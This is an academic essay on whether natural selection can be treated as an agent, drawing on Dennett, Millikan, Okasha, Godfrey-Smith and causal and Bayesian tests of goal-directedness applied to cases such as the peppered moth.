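Dennett's *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983) is mainly about how to interpret animals such as vervet monkeys, but its best-known example is a ground-nesting bird. When a predator comes near, the bird flutters away as if it had a broken wing. One can write out clever reasoning for the bird: the predator will soon find the chicks unless I distract it, it would follow me if it thought it could catch me, and it would think so if I seemed unable to fly.

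No bird reasons like this, but the reasoning still explains the behaviour, because birds whose displays drew predators away raised more chicks, and their chicks inherited the tendency. In a passage that von Bülow quotes, Dennett asked who had recognised this reason for the display, if not the bird or its ancestors, and answered, "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody." He used the term "free-floating rationale" for a reason that explains why a trait is as it is but that no mind ever held.

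The second half of this answer contradicts the apparent claim in the first half. Dennett insisted that selection does not represent reasons, even unconsciously. Saying that Mother Nature recognised the value of the display means that the display spread because it deceived predators, and would not have spread otherwise.

The blog post *Nature's Mind* (2005) applies the idea to ants that remove dead nestmates. The ants react to oleic acid, a chemical that corpses give off, and have no concept of death or hygiene. Removing corpses keeps the nest clean, but that is not the ants' own reason for doing it. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes its rivals' eggs out of the nest without knowing why this helps. Dennett contrasted the cuckoo with a human murderer who knows exactly what he is doing, and thought that many animals fall in between.

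### What the stance predicts

Finding a rationale for an existing trait is easier than predicting a trait. *Nature's Mind* claims that the stance has "great predictive power", and that if corpses gave off a different chemical, ants would probably have evolved to react to that one. A reader replied that the ants might have evolved a quite different strategy, and that the stance is better at explaining than predicting.

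The blog's author answered with an example from Dennett. If bats are the only predators of moths in some place, we should not expect the moths to have eye spots, because bats hardly use their eyes to hunt. This prediction is reasonable, but it follows from the fact alone that the spots would not help. Another blog post, *Dan Dennett, “Everybody talks that way”* (2015), objects on these grounds that free-floating rationales are redundant, because they make nothing more predictable than the pattern of facts behind them already does.

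In 1993 Dennett conceded that selection offers no guarantees, "only the rationales of hindsight". He was answering a critic, Jon Ringen, who had written that optimality principles predict how snails will evolve in response to a parasite that castrates them. Dennett replied that the snails may or may not evolve the best response. They could die out and take the parasite with them, or the two species could continue in a fairly stable cycle.

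The stance can also fail when useful variants do arise. We expect a rational agent not to have circular preferences, but we would have to attribute them to selection in rock-paper-scissors competition, where A outcompetes B, B outcompetes C, and C outcompetes A. Dennett does not discuss this case.

### Sons and daughters

The stance works much better for sex ratios. Most species produce about equal numbers of each sex. In many species, a planner who wanted the population to grow quickly would instead produce mostly daughters, because a few males could fertilise all the females. R. A. Fisher gave the standard explanation for the equal ratio in 1930.

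Every offspring has one father and one mother. If 100 males and 300 females have 1,200 young between them, the average male has 12 and the average female has 4. A mother who wanted as many grandchildren as possible would therefore have sons. But if mothers do this, males become more common and the advantage shrinks until it disappears when the numbers are equal.

Fisher's result is that parents as a whole invest equally in each sex. If a son takes twice as many resources to raise as a daughter, the sex ratio balances at one male for every two females, because the average male then has twice as many young as the average female, which exactly offsets the extra resources needed to raise him.

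In 1967 W. D. Hamilton considered species in which sons compete mainly with their brothers. Some small wasps lay their eggs in a patch, such as a single fly pupa. The young mate with each other there, and only the mated daughters leave to lay eggs elsewhere. If a single female lays in the patch, her sons can mate only with their sisters, so she needs just enough sons to fertilise her daughters. If several females lay there, extra sons can also win matings with other females' daughters. Hamilton calculated that with n females per patch, the stable share of sons is

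(n − 1) / 2n

The formula gives 25% sons for two females, 37.5% for four and 45% for ten, and approaches Fisher's 50% in large groups. For a single female it gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to mate with her daughters.

We naturally reach this result by imagining what a wasp would want, but we can also get it by counting gene copies. Suppose two females share each patch and each lays 20 eggs, half of them male. Each daughter that leaves will found a family with one mother and one father, so a female's daughters can fill the mothers' places and her sons the fathers'. A gene in the female passes to half her children on average, whatever their sex, so the number of its copies in the next generation depends on how many of these places her children fill.

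At first, each female's 10 daughters fill 10 places as mothers, and her 10 sons fill 10 of the patch's 20 places as fathers, for a total of 20. If a rare gene makes one female lay 5 sons and 15 daughters, the patch then has 15 males and 25 females. Her daughters fill 15 places as mothers, and her sons fill a third of the 25 places as fathers, or 8.3. Her total is 23.3, while almost every other female in the population still has 20, so the gene spreads.

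Once all females lay 5 sons and 15 daughters, each has a total of 30. A mutant that laid 4 or 6 sons would have about 29.8, so neither change would spread.

The general formula comes from asking when a small change in the share of sons makes no difference. Let r be the share of sons that the other females produce. If one female replaces a daughter with a son, she loses one place as a mother. Her sons also have one fewer female to mate with, which costs her 1/n of a place, because they get that share of the matings. On the other hand, the extra son takes matings from other females' sons, which gains her (n − 1)(1 − r) / nr places. The gain equals the loss when

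(n − 1)(1 − r) / nr = 1 + 1/n

and solving this for r gives (n − 1) / 2n. Nothing in the calculation refers to what a wasp, a gene or Mother Nature wants.

(The count assumes that mothers are equally related to their sons and daughters. Male wasps develop from unfertilised eggs, so inbreeding makes mothers more closely related to their daughters, and the best share of sons is slightly lower.)

The count also helps us decide which desire to attribute. The first female with the new gene has a total of 23.3, but the female that shares her patch has 26.7, because her 10 sons win most of the matings. If we assumed that wasps wanted to beat their neighbours, we would predict that the gene would fail. We would predict hardly any sons, however many females shared a patch, if we assumed that Mother Nature wanted the population to grow. The stance gives the right answer here only if we attribute a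 desire for as many gene copies as possible in the next generation, and we know to do this because we already understand how selection works.

### Can selection tell two traits apart?

Dennett's Mother Nature prefers one design to another for a reason, so there has to be a fact about which of an organism's traits was selected for. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who disliked evolutionary explanations of the mind, argued late in his career that there is often no such fact. In a frog's natural surroundings, nearly all the small dark things that fly past are insects, so snapping at insects and snapping at small dark moving things brought frogs the same meals. An engineer who had designed the frog could tell us which of the two she meant it to catch. Selection has no mind and therefore no such intention, and Fodor denied that any law of nature could settle the question instead.

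The usual reply comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who described a toy in which balls of several sizes fall through holes. Only the smallest balls, which are all green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size. A large ball painted green would still get stuck, so size makes the difference even if nobody ever paints one. In the same way, hearts spread because they pump blood, even though every heart that pumped also made a sound.

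The causes of an animal's survival do not always determine what a trait is for. Millikan argues that we can rule out that a frog's eye signals a shadow crossing its retina, because a shadow does nothing to keep a frog alive. But the cause of its survival could be the fly, the nutrition or particular proteins in the fly, and she thinks that there is no principle for choosing among these. She calls this vagueness "local", meaning that uncertainty about what frogs' eyes are for does not make the purpose of hearts uncertain.

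Sober's reply to Fodor succeeds, but it also weakens Dennett's case for Mother Nature. Ringen had argued that biologists can establish what a trait was selected for without treating selection as a designer. Dennett disagreed, partly because real cases are hard to identify in practice. Millikan points out that this sort of argument mistakes a lack of evidence about history for a lack of historical facts. If a trait's causal history settles what it was selected for, we may need the intentional stance to make a good guess, but whether the guess is true doesn't depend on the stance.

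### Does Mother Nature have beliefs?

Millikan agrees with Dennett that biologists need to talk about purposes. But Dennett holds that we interpret all design, natural or human, through the intentional stance, while Millikan thinks the intentional stance itself depends on the design stance.

She argues that a few sensible actions by an animal give us no reason to predict more unless we think that something designed the animal to behave sensibly. Natural selection fills that role for animals. Likewise, if a few ink marks on a sheet of paper matched the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm, we would have no reason to expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city unless we thought that someone had drawn a map.

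The same argument does not justify attributing rationality to selection, since nothing designed it. Millikan also finds nothing in the process that resembles belief or inference. Saying that Nature wanted an animal to see, believed that a lens would help, and therefore made one tells us nothing new, and we could say the same of any adaptation. In a passage she quotes, Dennett defends intentional language by arguing that biologists could do without it only "at enormous cost" in generality and convenience. She replies that this is true of language about purposes but not of language about beliefs.

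Von Bülow tests the point by asking whether Mother Nature could ever be wrong. To explain what people do, we need to know what they believe, because they sometimes act on false beliefs. A driver who wants to stop may press the clutch because he thinks it is the brake. If Mother Nature "believes" that good eyesight helps wolves to reproduce, the belief could be false only if short-sighted wolves left more cubs by luck. Von Bülow thinks this is so unlikely over many generations that we can ignore it. Mother Nature's beliefs then always match the facts, so the facts alone can explain everything.

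He understates the role of chance, since even a useful new mutation usually dies out. But his conclusion still holds, because a biologist would explain such a loss by drift and not by a mistaken belief. A defender of Dennett could also cite outdated traits, such as a sickle-cell gene that persists after malaria has gone, as a sign that Mother Nature holds an outdated belief. But the genotypes' fitnesses in the absence of malaria explain the gene's slow decline without attributing any belief to her.

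Von Bülow does not think that the design stance suits selection either. An archaeologist can infer a hammer's handle from its head, but nobody can infer one part of the selection process from another. He proposes a simpler "selection stance", in which an observer assumes only that a process keeps favouring things with more of some quality, and predicts that the things that remain after a long time will have a lot of it. The stance also fits genetic algorithms and the way the immune system multiplies effective antibodies.

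Von Bülow's proposal is closer to how biologists reason, but it has limits, most of which he acknowledges. He has no formal version of it. Biologists also cannot use it to work out what helps an organism reproduce. To see why a broken-wing display works on a fox, a biologist still has to treat the fox as wanting a meal and believing it has found an easy one, though she then takes the intentional stance towards the fox, not towards selection. The proposal also assumes that selection makes progress in some quality. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows that this assumption is safe only if the quality is success against current rivals.

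### Darwinian paranoia

Peter Godfrey-Smith objects to how such language affects the people who use it. He borrowed the term "Darwinian paranoia" from the biologist Richard Francis for the tendency to see reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome. He argued that once people have an explanation in terms of somebody's agenda, they are reluctant to settle for one without an agenda.

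Dennett called the label a brilliant stroke of propaganda. He expected Godfrey-Smith's book to contain embarrassing cases of biologists misled by this way of thinking, but found none.

Veit tries to supply some. One involves *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, the mat-forming bacterium from the experiment on evolvability. Cells that don't make the glue holding a mat together still benefit from the oxygen at the surface, and if they multiply, the mat collapses. Biologists called these cells cheats and thought groups had to overcome cheating before they could evolve into larger organisms. But Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues found in 2014 that groups did better if their life cycle included the cheats than if it eliminated them, because the cheats could leave a doomed mat and start a new one.

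In another bacterium, *Myxococcus xanthus*, a cheating strain that could not form spores alone caused cooperation to collapse. It then mutated into a type that could form spores alone and also outcompeted the others. The biologist Corina Tarnita recommends calling such cells "producers" and "non-producers", so that researchers don't prejudge which are harmful.

These cases only partly answer Dennett's challenge. They suggest that a loaded word discouraged biologists from considering a hypothesis, but Veit allows that the mistake may have been calling these particular cells cheats rather than thinking in terms of agents. Both cases also concern products of selection, and neither involves treating selection itself as an agent.

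Veit has better evidence that the language can seem more helpful than it is. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and viewers readily attributed goals to the shapes. Since people see goals so readily, even in moving shapes, a biologist's feeling that the idea of Mother Nature makes sense of a trait is weak evidence that it does.

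### Unity of purpose

Samir Okasha thinks that type 2 thinking, which treats selection as the agent, often goes too far. According to Veit, Okasha's complaint is that the metaphor encourages people to picture selection as a directed process that leads to ever higher fitness and perfectly adapted organisms, not that selection literally has no beliefs, which everyone knows.

Type 1 thinking, which treats an organism as the agent, can be justified if the organism has what Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to a single goal, the organism's fitness. A wolf's legs, eyes and teeth all help it to leave cubs, so it makes sense to ask what a wolf would do to leave more cubs.

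Some organisms fall short of this. In certain flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (the structures that release energy in cells) stop the plant from making pollen. These genes pass to the next generation through seeds but not through pollen, so they gain if the plant makes more seeds instead. Most of the plant's other genes pass through both. Wilson reports that Okasha says we can treat this male sterility as a goal of the mitochondrial genes but not of the plant.

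Wilson objects that hardly any organism would qualify as an agent if a single conflict of this kind ruled it out. People also have conflicting motives, and we still regard them as agents. We could even say that the plant tolerates its mitochondria. He concludes that unity of purpose comes in degrees, so it is a poor rule for deciding exactly when to stop treating an organism as an agent. It can still serve as a guide to when the language of agency is likely to mislead.

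Okasha states his condition for organisms, but applying it to selection helps to explain why type 2 thinking is riskier. In many plants with male sterility, selection has also spread genes in the cell nucleus that restore pollen. If selection were an agent, it would have wanted both to stop the plant from making pollen and to restart it. We could split the agent in two, one for each set of genes, but then we would be treating genes as agents instead of selection.

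### Useful to whom?

Dennett's stance cannot give a yes-or-no answer to whether selection is an agent, because treating something as rational improves our predictions only by some degree, and that degree depends on what other methods of prediction we have. A naturalist who wants to know why a bird drags its wing has good reason to ask what Mother Nature intended, because the question leads her to look for a predator, while a geneticist who can count gene copies can derive Hamilton's sex ratios without treating selection as rational.

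Both observers are judging the same population, so the verdict depends partly on what each one knows. Dennett would reply that the patterns the stance reveals are real, whoever happens to notice them. Von Bülow accepts this but argues that a pattern can be real without an agent behind it who appreciated it. The broken-wing display spread because it fooled predators, and this would be true even if nobody had ever thought of Mother Nature.

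## Behavioural and causal tests of goal-directedness

Some philosophers and AI researchers have looked for tests that depend less on the observer than Dennett's intentional stance does. They ask what a system does when something disturbs it, or what it would do if its actions had different effects.

### Persistence and plasticity

In 1950 Gerd Sommerhoff, and later the philosopher Ernest Nagel, identified two marks of goal-directed behaviour. A system is persistent if it returns to its course after a disturbance, and plastic if it can reach its goal from many starting points. A homing torpedo is persistent because it corrects its path when a current pushes it aside, and plastic because it can reach the target ship from a wide range of launch sites.

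These conditions are close to Flint's attractor definition, and they also count a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl as goal-directed. To exclude the ball, Nagel required that persistence and plasticity come from an independent mechanism, such as the governor that controls an engine's speed, and not just from the laws of nature. Daniel McShea objects that governors obey the laws of nature too, and sees no principled way to make the distinction.

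### McShea's fields

In McShea's account, a goal-directed system consists of a small entity that moves or changes inside a larger structure that directs it. He calls this structure a field, in a broad sense that includes a chemical gradient or a set of waypoints leading ships to a harbour. A field must be physical, cover a wide area and change slowly compared with the entity. For example, a sea turtle uses the Earth's magnetic field to find its way back to breed on the beach where it hatched. If a current carries the turtle away, the field can still guide it back.

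McShea thinks that the turtle needs its brain but that only the magnetic field provides direction. This seems too strong, because young turtles apparently imprint on the magnetic conditions at their home beach. Two turtles from different beaches can therefore swim in different directions through the same field because of differences in their brains.

He presents the theory as an empirical claim about the goal-directed systems we know, not a definition. A car could in principle reach its destination by following a pre-programmed list of turns, but the slightest error would stop it from getting there. He accepts that the ball in the bowl is goal-directed to a small degree.

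McShea also counts natural selection as goal-directed. His example is the white-throated rail, a bird from Madagascar that colonised the island of Aldabra more than 130,000 years ago. The island probably had no predators, so the birds could feed and nest on the ground, and wind could blow flying birds out to sea. They evolved into a flightless form, which died out when the sea covered the island. After the island re-emerged, the same species recolonised it and became flightless again. In McShea's terms, the lineage is the entity and the island's ecology is the field. He admits that this restates natural selection, but thinks it reveals a structure that selection shares with turtles and torpedoes.

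The rails are better evidence of repeatability than of plasticity, since both colonisations began with the same species. Octopuses and vertebrates, which evolved camera-like eyes from very different starting points, are a better example of plasticity.

McShea's claim that ecological fields are stable enough wherever selection occurs is a more serious problem. In rock-paper-scissors, the population's own mix of strategies directs how it evolves, so the directing conditions change as fast as the population does. His theory suits selection by a lasting feature of the environment, such as an absence of predators, much better than frequency-dependent selection.

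McShea and Gunnar Babcock argue that something can be goal-directed without being an agent. In *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), they describe a beetle that moves away from a dung pile wherever it starts. They think an entity's degree of agency depends on fields inside it that direct its parts. By this standard, the rail lineage was goal-directed but had little agency, because the ecology that directed it was outside the birds.

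### The causal definition of an agent

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a causal test, in which an agent is a system that would change its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) if its actions affected the world differently. They contrast an agent with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, but wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares that chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, compared with 30% if it goes left. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, these figures swap, and a mouse that learns of the change will go left.

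To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a "mechanism" that determines how the variable depends on its causes. The variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds of finding cheese on each side. An experimenter changes one mechanism, runs many trials so that the mouse can learn, and observes whether the policy changes too.

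The mouse's choice counts as a decision, and the cheese as its utility (something it seeks for its own sake), if two things are true:

- The policy responds to a change in the odds of finding cheese, even if getting the cheese has no further effects.
- The policy stops responding if the mouse's choice no longer affects anything.

The mouse's position matters to it only as a means of getting cheese, so position is not a utility. If position made no difference to getting cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice.

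Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether one includes the process that created it. If someone converts a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, as an agent, but they generally do not count the finished program, whose policy no longer changes.

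### The peppered moth

The peppered moth provides the kind of natural experiment this test requires. Most peppered moths in Britain were once pale and speckled. During the industrial revolution, soot darkened the trees where they rest by day, and a dark form became common. Since about 1970, the dark form has declined rapidly as the air has become cleaner.

The usual explanation is that birds eat the moths that stand out against the bark. By the 1990s many biologists doubted the evidence, because earlier researchers had pinned dead moths to tree trunks or released live ones at unnaturally high densities. Critics also argued that moths rarely rest on trunks. The biologist Michael Majerus designed a larger experiment to answer them, but died in 2009 before publishing it. Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed his results in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012).

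Majerus released 4,864 moths over six years in a large garden near Cambridge. Each night he put one moth in a netting sleeve on each of 12 branches, and he removed the sleeves before dawn. He assumed that predators had eaten any moths missing four hours after sunrise. He saw birds eat about a quarter of the missing moths.

In total, 100 of the 342 dark moths disappeared (29%), compared with 963 of the 4,522 pale ones (21%). Allowing for differences between years, Cook and colleagues estimated that a dark moth's chance of surviving the day was 9% lower than a pale moth's, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 16%. Adult moths live for several days, so this daily difference is enough to explain the long-term decline. Dark moths made up 12% of those caught nearby in 2001 and 1% in 2007.

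Majerus also answered some of the other objections. Of 135 wild moths he found resting, 35% were on trunks, and a separate experiment found no significant difference in how often bats ate the two forms.

### Is the moth population an agent?

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their test with a mouse and machines, so we have to choose the variables ourselves to apply it to moths. We can treat a moth's colour as the action. Colour affects whether the moth survives, and survival affects how many offspring it leaves. The policy is then the share of dark moths in the population, because this gives the probability that a moth is dark.

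Cleaner bark changed how colour affects survival, and the policy, the share of dark moths, changed in response. If colour had made no difference to anything, the state of the bark would not have affected that share. The utility is the number of offspring, and survival is only a means to it, just as the mouse's position is only a means. Suppose a researcher collected the same number of eggs from every moth before any bird could reach it, and raised the next generation from those eggs. Birds would still eat more of the conspicuous moths, but the population would stop adapting to the bark.

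With these variables, the evolving population passes the test, and selection is how its policy changes. A single moth fails with respect to colour, because an adult moth doesn't change colour when the bark does. The moth resembles the finished program, while the population over many generations resembles the process of reinforcement learning. *In mathematical terms, what separates agents that could arise from natural selection* also allows a lineage to count as an agent, while accepting that this makes the term less precise.

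Unlike Flint's and McShea's accounts, this test distinguishes selection from a rolling ball. Dark moths became rarer because of how being dark affected them. A ball in a bowl responds to the slope, not to any effect of its own position. If someone reshapes the bowl, the ball will come to rest somewhere else, but it would still roll to the bottom if its position had no effect on anything.

The result is still weaker than the word "agent" implies. Kenton and colleagues say informally that an agent chooses an action because it "expects" a certain outcome, but their test does not check for expectations. The moth population adapted only because birds had already eaten the more visible moths. The adaptation also required the right variants, and Cook and colleagues cite genetic evidence that the dark form arose from a single recent mutation.

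The labels also depend on the variables we choose. If we left offspring out of the model, the procedure would identify survival as the utility. The later *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* adds that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

Evolving populations often violate those assumptions. One is that an agent always maximises its expected utility. If we treat the population in the Prisoner's Dilemma as a single agent trying to maximise its average number of offspring, it fails, because it settles where that average is lowest. The assumption fits better if we treat each organism as a separate player. Another assumption is that an agent doesn't switch between equally good policies for no reason, but drift makes a population do that. Kenton and colleagues warn that without these assumptions, the procedure may find agents that aren't there. The moths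 therefore show that selection responds to consequences, but not that a population has the unified purpose we would expect of an agent.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use probability to compare two explanations of what a system does. A device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An agent is something that chooses outputs to maximise some function, perhaps with occasional errors. Let D be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over possible devices, and G its probability averaged over possible goals, with each average weighted by how plausible the candidates were beforehand. If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, then

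probability that the system is an agent = G / (G + D)

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent was assumed to have the goal of reaching one of the balloons, and a device to react only to its last move and the square in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were almost 300 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest route was 36.

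Orseau and colleagues present this method as a formal version of Dennett's stances. They call the probability subjective because it still depends on the observer's prior assumptions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues had tested the method only in small grids.

They did not apply their method to evolution, but it would probably classify the moths as a device. The agents in their experiments make the best choice with a fixed probability. Such an agent, if its goal were to leave as many offspring as possible, would choose the dark colour equally rarely in every year after the bark became clean. Instead, the dark share near Cambridge shrank over several years, much as the equation for p′ would predict if dark moths had a constant disadvantage.

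The agent explanation does better when behaviour is complicated but its goal is simple. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that picks moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of numbers, while the agent description is simply that it wants to win. Listing every mutation in a lineage that evolves an eye would also take a long time, but "it wants to leave offspring" gives us no reason to expect an eye.

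Kenton and colleagues object that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it might classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. They also point out that it can't work when there are very few possible behaviours, because a direct description of them is already so short that adding a goal can't shorten it. A choice between dark and pale comes close to this case.

### Okasha's four concepts

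In *The Concept of Agent in Biology* (2024), Samir Okasha distinguishes four ways biologists use the word "agent". He is mainly concerned with organisms, and even calling organisms agents is controversial. *Biological agency* rejects the claim that organisms have a kind of agency that neither their mechanisms nor natural selection can explain.

The most demanding concept is the intentional agent, which has a mental representation of its goal. The moth population clearly isn't one, and neither is any other population under selection.

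In economics, a rational agent makes consistent choices, with no circular preferences, and it doesn't need a mind to do so. Selection with constant fitnesses meets this condition because the fitter of any two variants tends to replace the other. Selection fails it when variants beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Okasha takes from AI the concept of an intelligent agent, which senses its surroundings and changes what it does accordingly. Even a thermostat fits this definition, and so does the moth population if we count the deaths of conspicuous moths as a way of sensing the colour of the bark.

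The least demanding concept is the minimal agent, which does something instead of having something happen to it. In an example Okasha borrows from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a rat that presses a lever moves its own paw, but if a scientist moves the paw, the rat has done nothing. It is hard to say which case the moths resemble, because birds removed the dark moths, much as the scientist moved the paw, but the surviving moths produced the paler generation that followed. The population therefore fits the concept of an intelligent agent more clearly than that of a minimal one, although Okasha considers the minimal concept easier to satisfy. His ordering makes more sense for organisms, which have a clearer boundary between inside and outside than a population does.

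## Degrees of Darwinian selection

The moths near Cambridge are a clear case of natural selection, but other cases are harder to classify. Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, give the example of the cells of a worker ant. The cells vary, some of their mutations affect how well they reproduce, and they pass those mutations on when they divide. They are evolving by natural selection under a minimal definition, but this process will never produce anything like an eye.

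The example comes from a symposium on Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), which treats selection as a matter of degree. Godfrey-Smith calls any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection a Darwinian population. Such a population requires, at a minimum, variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. Paradigm cases have further features that allow complex adaptations to evolve, while marginal cases only partly meet the minimum requirements.

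### Five parameters

Godfrey-Smith uses five parameters to place a population between these extremes. The first is the fidelity of inheritance, H. If it is too low, a population loses adaptations faster than it gains them. For example, if a variant leaves 10% more offspring than its rivals, but more than one in eleven of those offspring fail to inherit it, the variant will disappear, because 1.1 × 10/11 = 1. Perfect fidelity would also be a problem, since there would be no new mutations. The abundance of variation, V, is therefore a separate parameter.

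The third parameter, α, measures competition, or how much one individual's success in reproducing reduces the chances of others. In Sterelny's example, a strip of city separates two hills in Canberra, so possums on one hill rarely compete with possums on the other, and there is no sharp answer to whether they form one population or two. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) agrees that reproductive competition is a core feature of paradigm cases, but adds a condition based on exchangeability, roughly whether one individual could take another's place.

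The fourth, C, is the smoothness of the fitness landscape. It is high when small changes to an organism make small differences to its fitness. A well-known model of how the eye evolved assumes that every slight improvement in sharpness of vision slightly increases fitness. If partly evolved eyes were useless, a population would have no path from a light-sensitive patch to a lens.

The last parameter, S, is how much differences in reproduction depend on individuals' intrinsic features. If lightning kills one of two nearly identical animals and the other has many offspring, their intrinsic features don't explain the difference in reproduction. Songs and ideas may often score low on S too. A review of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that a tune's success can depend on the record company's advertising rather than the tune itself.

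### Why drift scores low on S

When drift dominates, most differences in reproduction come from chance events like the lightning strike. A variant may spread, but only because its carriers were lucky, and their offspring don't inherit that luck.

Sometimes offspring inherit the cause of their parents' success even though it is not intrinsic to the parents. Possums tend to live near where they were born, so the young of a possum in a safe valley will probably be safe as well. Godfrey-Smith argues that this leads to very little, because the population can become concentrated in the better places but the possums themselves stay the same.

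It makes more sense to apply S to the average success of each variant than to the offspring numbers of individuals. If S were the share of all variation in offspring number that comes from intrinsic differences, almost everything would score low. Suppose that half of a population has a 10% advantage, and that offspring numbers follow Poisson distributions with means of 1.1 and 1. The advantage contributes 0.0025 to the variance and chance contributes 1.05, so S would be about 0.2% by this measure, even though drift would hardly affect the variants' shares of a population of a million. When S is applied to averages, it is high in a large population and low in a small one, where a few accidents can decide which variant does better.

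### Cells, trees and other doubtful reproducers

Three more parameters describe how new individuals arise. The bottleneck, B, is high if each new individual starts from something very small, such as a single cell. A mutation in a fertilised egg ends up in nearly every cell of the new animal, so selection can act on its effects throughout the body. G is high if only specialised cells, the germ line, can give rise to the next generation. Integration, I, is how far the parts depend on each other and work as a unit. A human scores high on all three, and a herd of buffalo that grows and then splits in two scores low.

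As an organism's scores rise on these parameters, its cells become a less typical Darwinian population, a process Godfrey-Smith calls de-Darwinizing. The cells still vary. Godfrey-Smith estimates that each division of a human cell introduces about 1.8 single-letter DNA changes, so two cells whose lineages separated 40 divisions ago differ by about 144. But only germ cells can leave descendants in the next generation, and whether a cell joins the germ line usually depends on its position in the embryo rather than on its own features. Cancer cells escape some of these restrictions and compete with their neighbours again, but their lineages normally end when the body dies.

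Aspens raise the question of what counts as reproduction. Hundreds or thousands of trunks can grow from one root system, and many botanists regard new trunks as growth rather than reproduction because they are genetically the same individual. The ecologist Daniel Janzen extended this reasoning to dandelions that produce seeds without sex. He described all the plants descended from one such seed as a very large tree that puts no resources into a trunk.

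Godfrey-Smith objects that by this standard, a bacterium that divides without mutating is only growing, although bacteria clearly evolve. The trunks aren't quite identical either, since distant parts of a grove may have been accumulating separate mutations for thousands of years. He therefore treats the difference between reproduction and growth as a matter of degree.

The table compares five cases. The scores are rough judgements, not Godfrey-Smith's own figures, although he places humans near the paradigm corner and gives body cells a low S. Critics say the parameters are hard or impossible to measure, and he accepts that this is a difficulty.

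| Case | H | V | α | C | S | B, G and I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria in a flask | High | High | High | Fairly high | High | Hardly apply to single cells |
| A mammal species | High | High | High locally | Fairly high | High | All high |
| Cells within a body | High | Low, but rises with age | Low, except in cancer | Unclear | Low | Hardly apply to single cells |
| Trunks in an aspen grove | High | Low | Moderate | Unclear | Moderate | Wide bottleneck, no separate germ line, partly integrated |
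| Pebbles on a beach | None | Falls over time | Almost none | High | High | Do not apply |

### Selection by persistence alone

Something like selection can happen to pebbles, even though they do not reproduce. Suppose a beach has 100 flint pebbles and 900 chalk ones, and each year the waves destroy 10% of the flint and 50% of the chalk. After five years, 59 flint pebbles and 28 chalk ones remain, so the share of flint has risen from 10% to 68%. The equation for p′ describes this change exactly if we treat the chance of surviving a year as fitness.

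Frédéric Bouchard and W. Ford Doolittle argue that differences in persistence can be enough for natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Papale's 2021 reformulation of Lewontin's principles, which also drops reproduction and keeps only variation in fitness and a form of inheritance that belongs to the population as a whole. *Functions and Populations* discusses a theory in which a population is a collection of individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing. The pebbles would not be a population under this theory, because the chalk wears away just as fast without the flint.

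Godfrey-Smith accepts that persistence can sometimes stand in for reproduction, but thinks it is a less effective way to produce new features. Dennett objects that Godfrey-Smith gives no reason for thinking it less effective. Dennett thinks a thing can change while it persists, as a university's student body keeps some of its character while students come and go. Before reproducing cells existed, networks of chemical reactions may have lasted and grown at different rates, providing a stable setting for new features to develop.

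Selection through persistence alone is probably weaker than selection through reproduction, because reproduction can make rare combinations of changes likely. For example, a new organ might require two mutations, each of which occurs in one birth in a million, in an asexual population of a million. If both had to occur in the same birth, the wait would be about a million generations. But if the first mutation gives a 10% advantage on its own, its carriers can become a majority in roughly 150 generations. After that, the second mutation will occur in one of them in most generations. A pebble that happened to become harder would not make copies of itself, so any further improvement would have to occur in that same pebble.

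Growth can partly substitute for reproduction, since an aspen grove that doubles in size has twice as many places for the next mutation to occur. Dennett's chemical networks might have benefited from growth in the same way. Persistence without growth or reproduction is closer to filtering a fixed set of objects, which can at best leave the most durable of them, such as the hardest pebble on a beach.

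### Beavers, acacias and single letters of DNA

Sterelny doubts that S should refer to intrinsic features. A beaver's lodge and the safety it provides are outside the beaver, yet beavers with better lodges left more young, and lodge-building improved over many generations. He thinks it matters more whether organisms control the causes that make offspring resemble their parents. This account seems better than Godfrey-Smith's because it distinguishes the lodge, which depends on how beavers build, from a safe valley that possums happen to be born in.

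Sterelny also argues that a marginal population can have impressive products. Some acacias grow hollow structures that house ants, and the ants defend the tree. The partnership looks well designed, but the trees and ants reproduce separately rather than as a unit. Godfrey-Smith replies that the trees and the ants are two good Darwinian populations, each of which forms part of the other's environment. Selection within each population can explain that population's traits. His reply is convincing, and it suggests that we should identify the reproducing populations behind an intricate arrangement in nature before calling the whole arrangement an optimizer.

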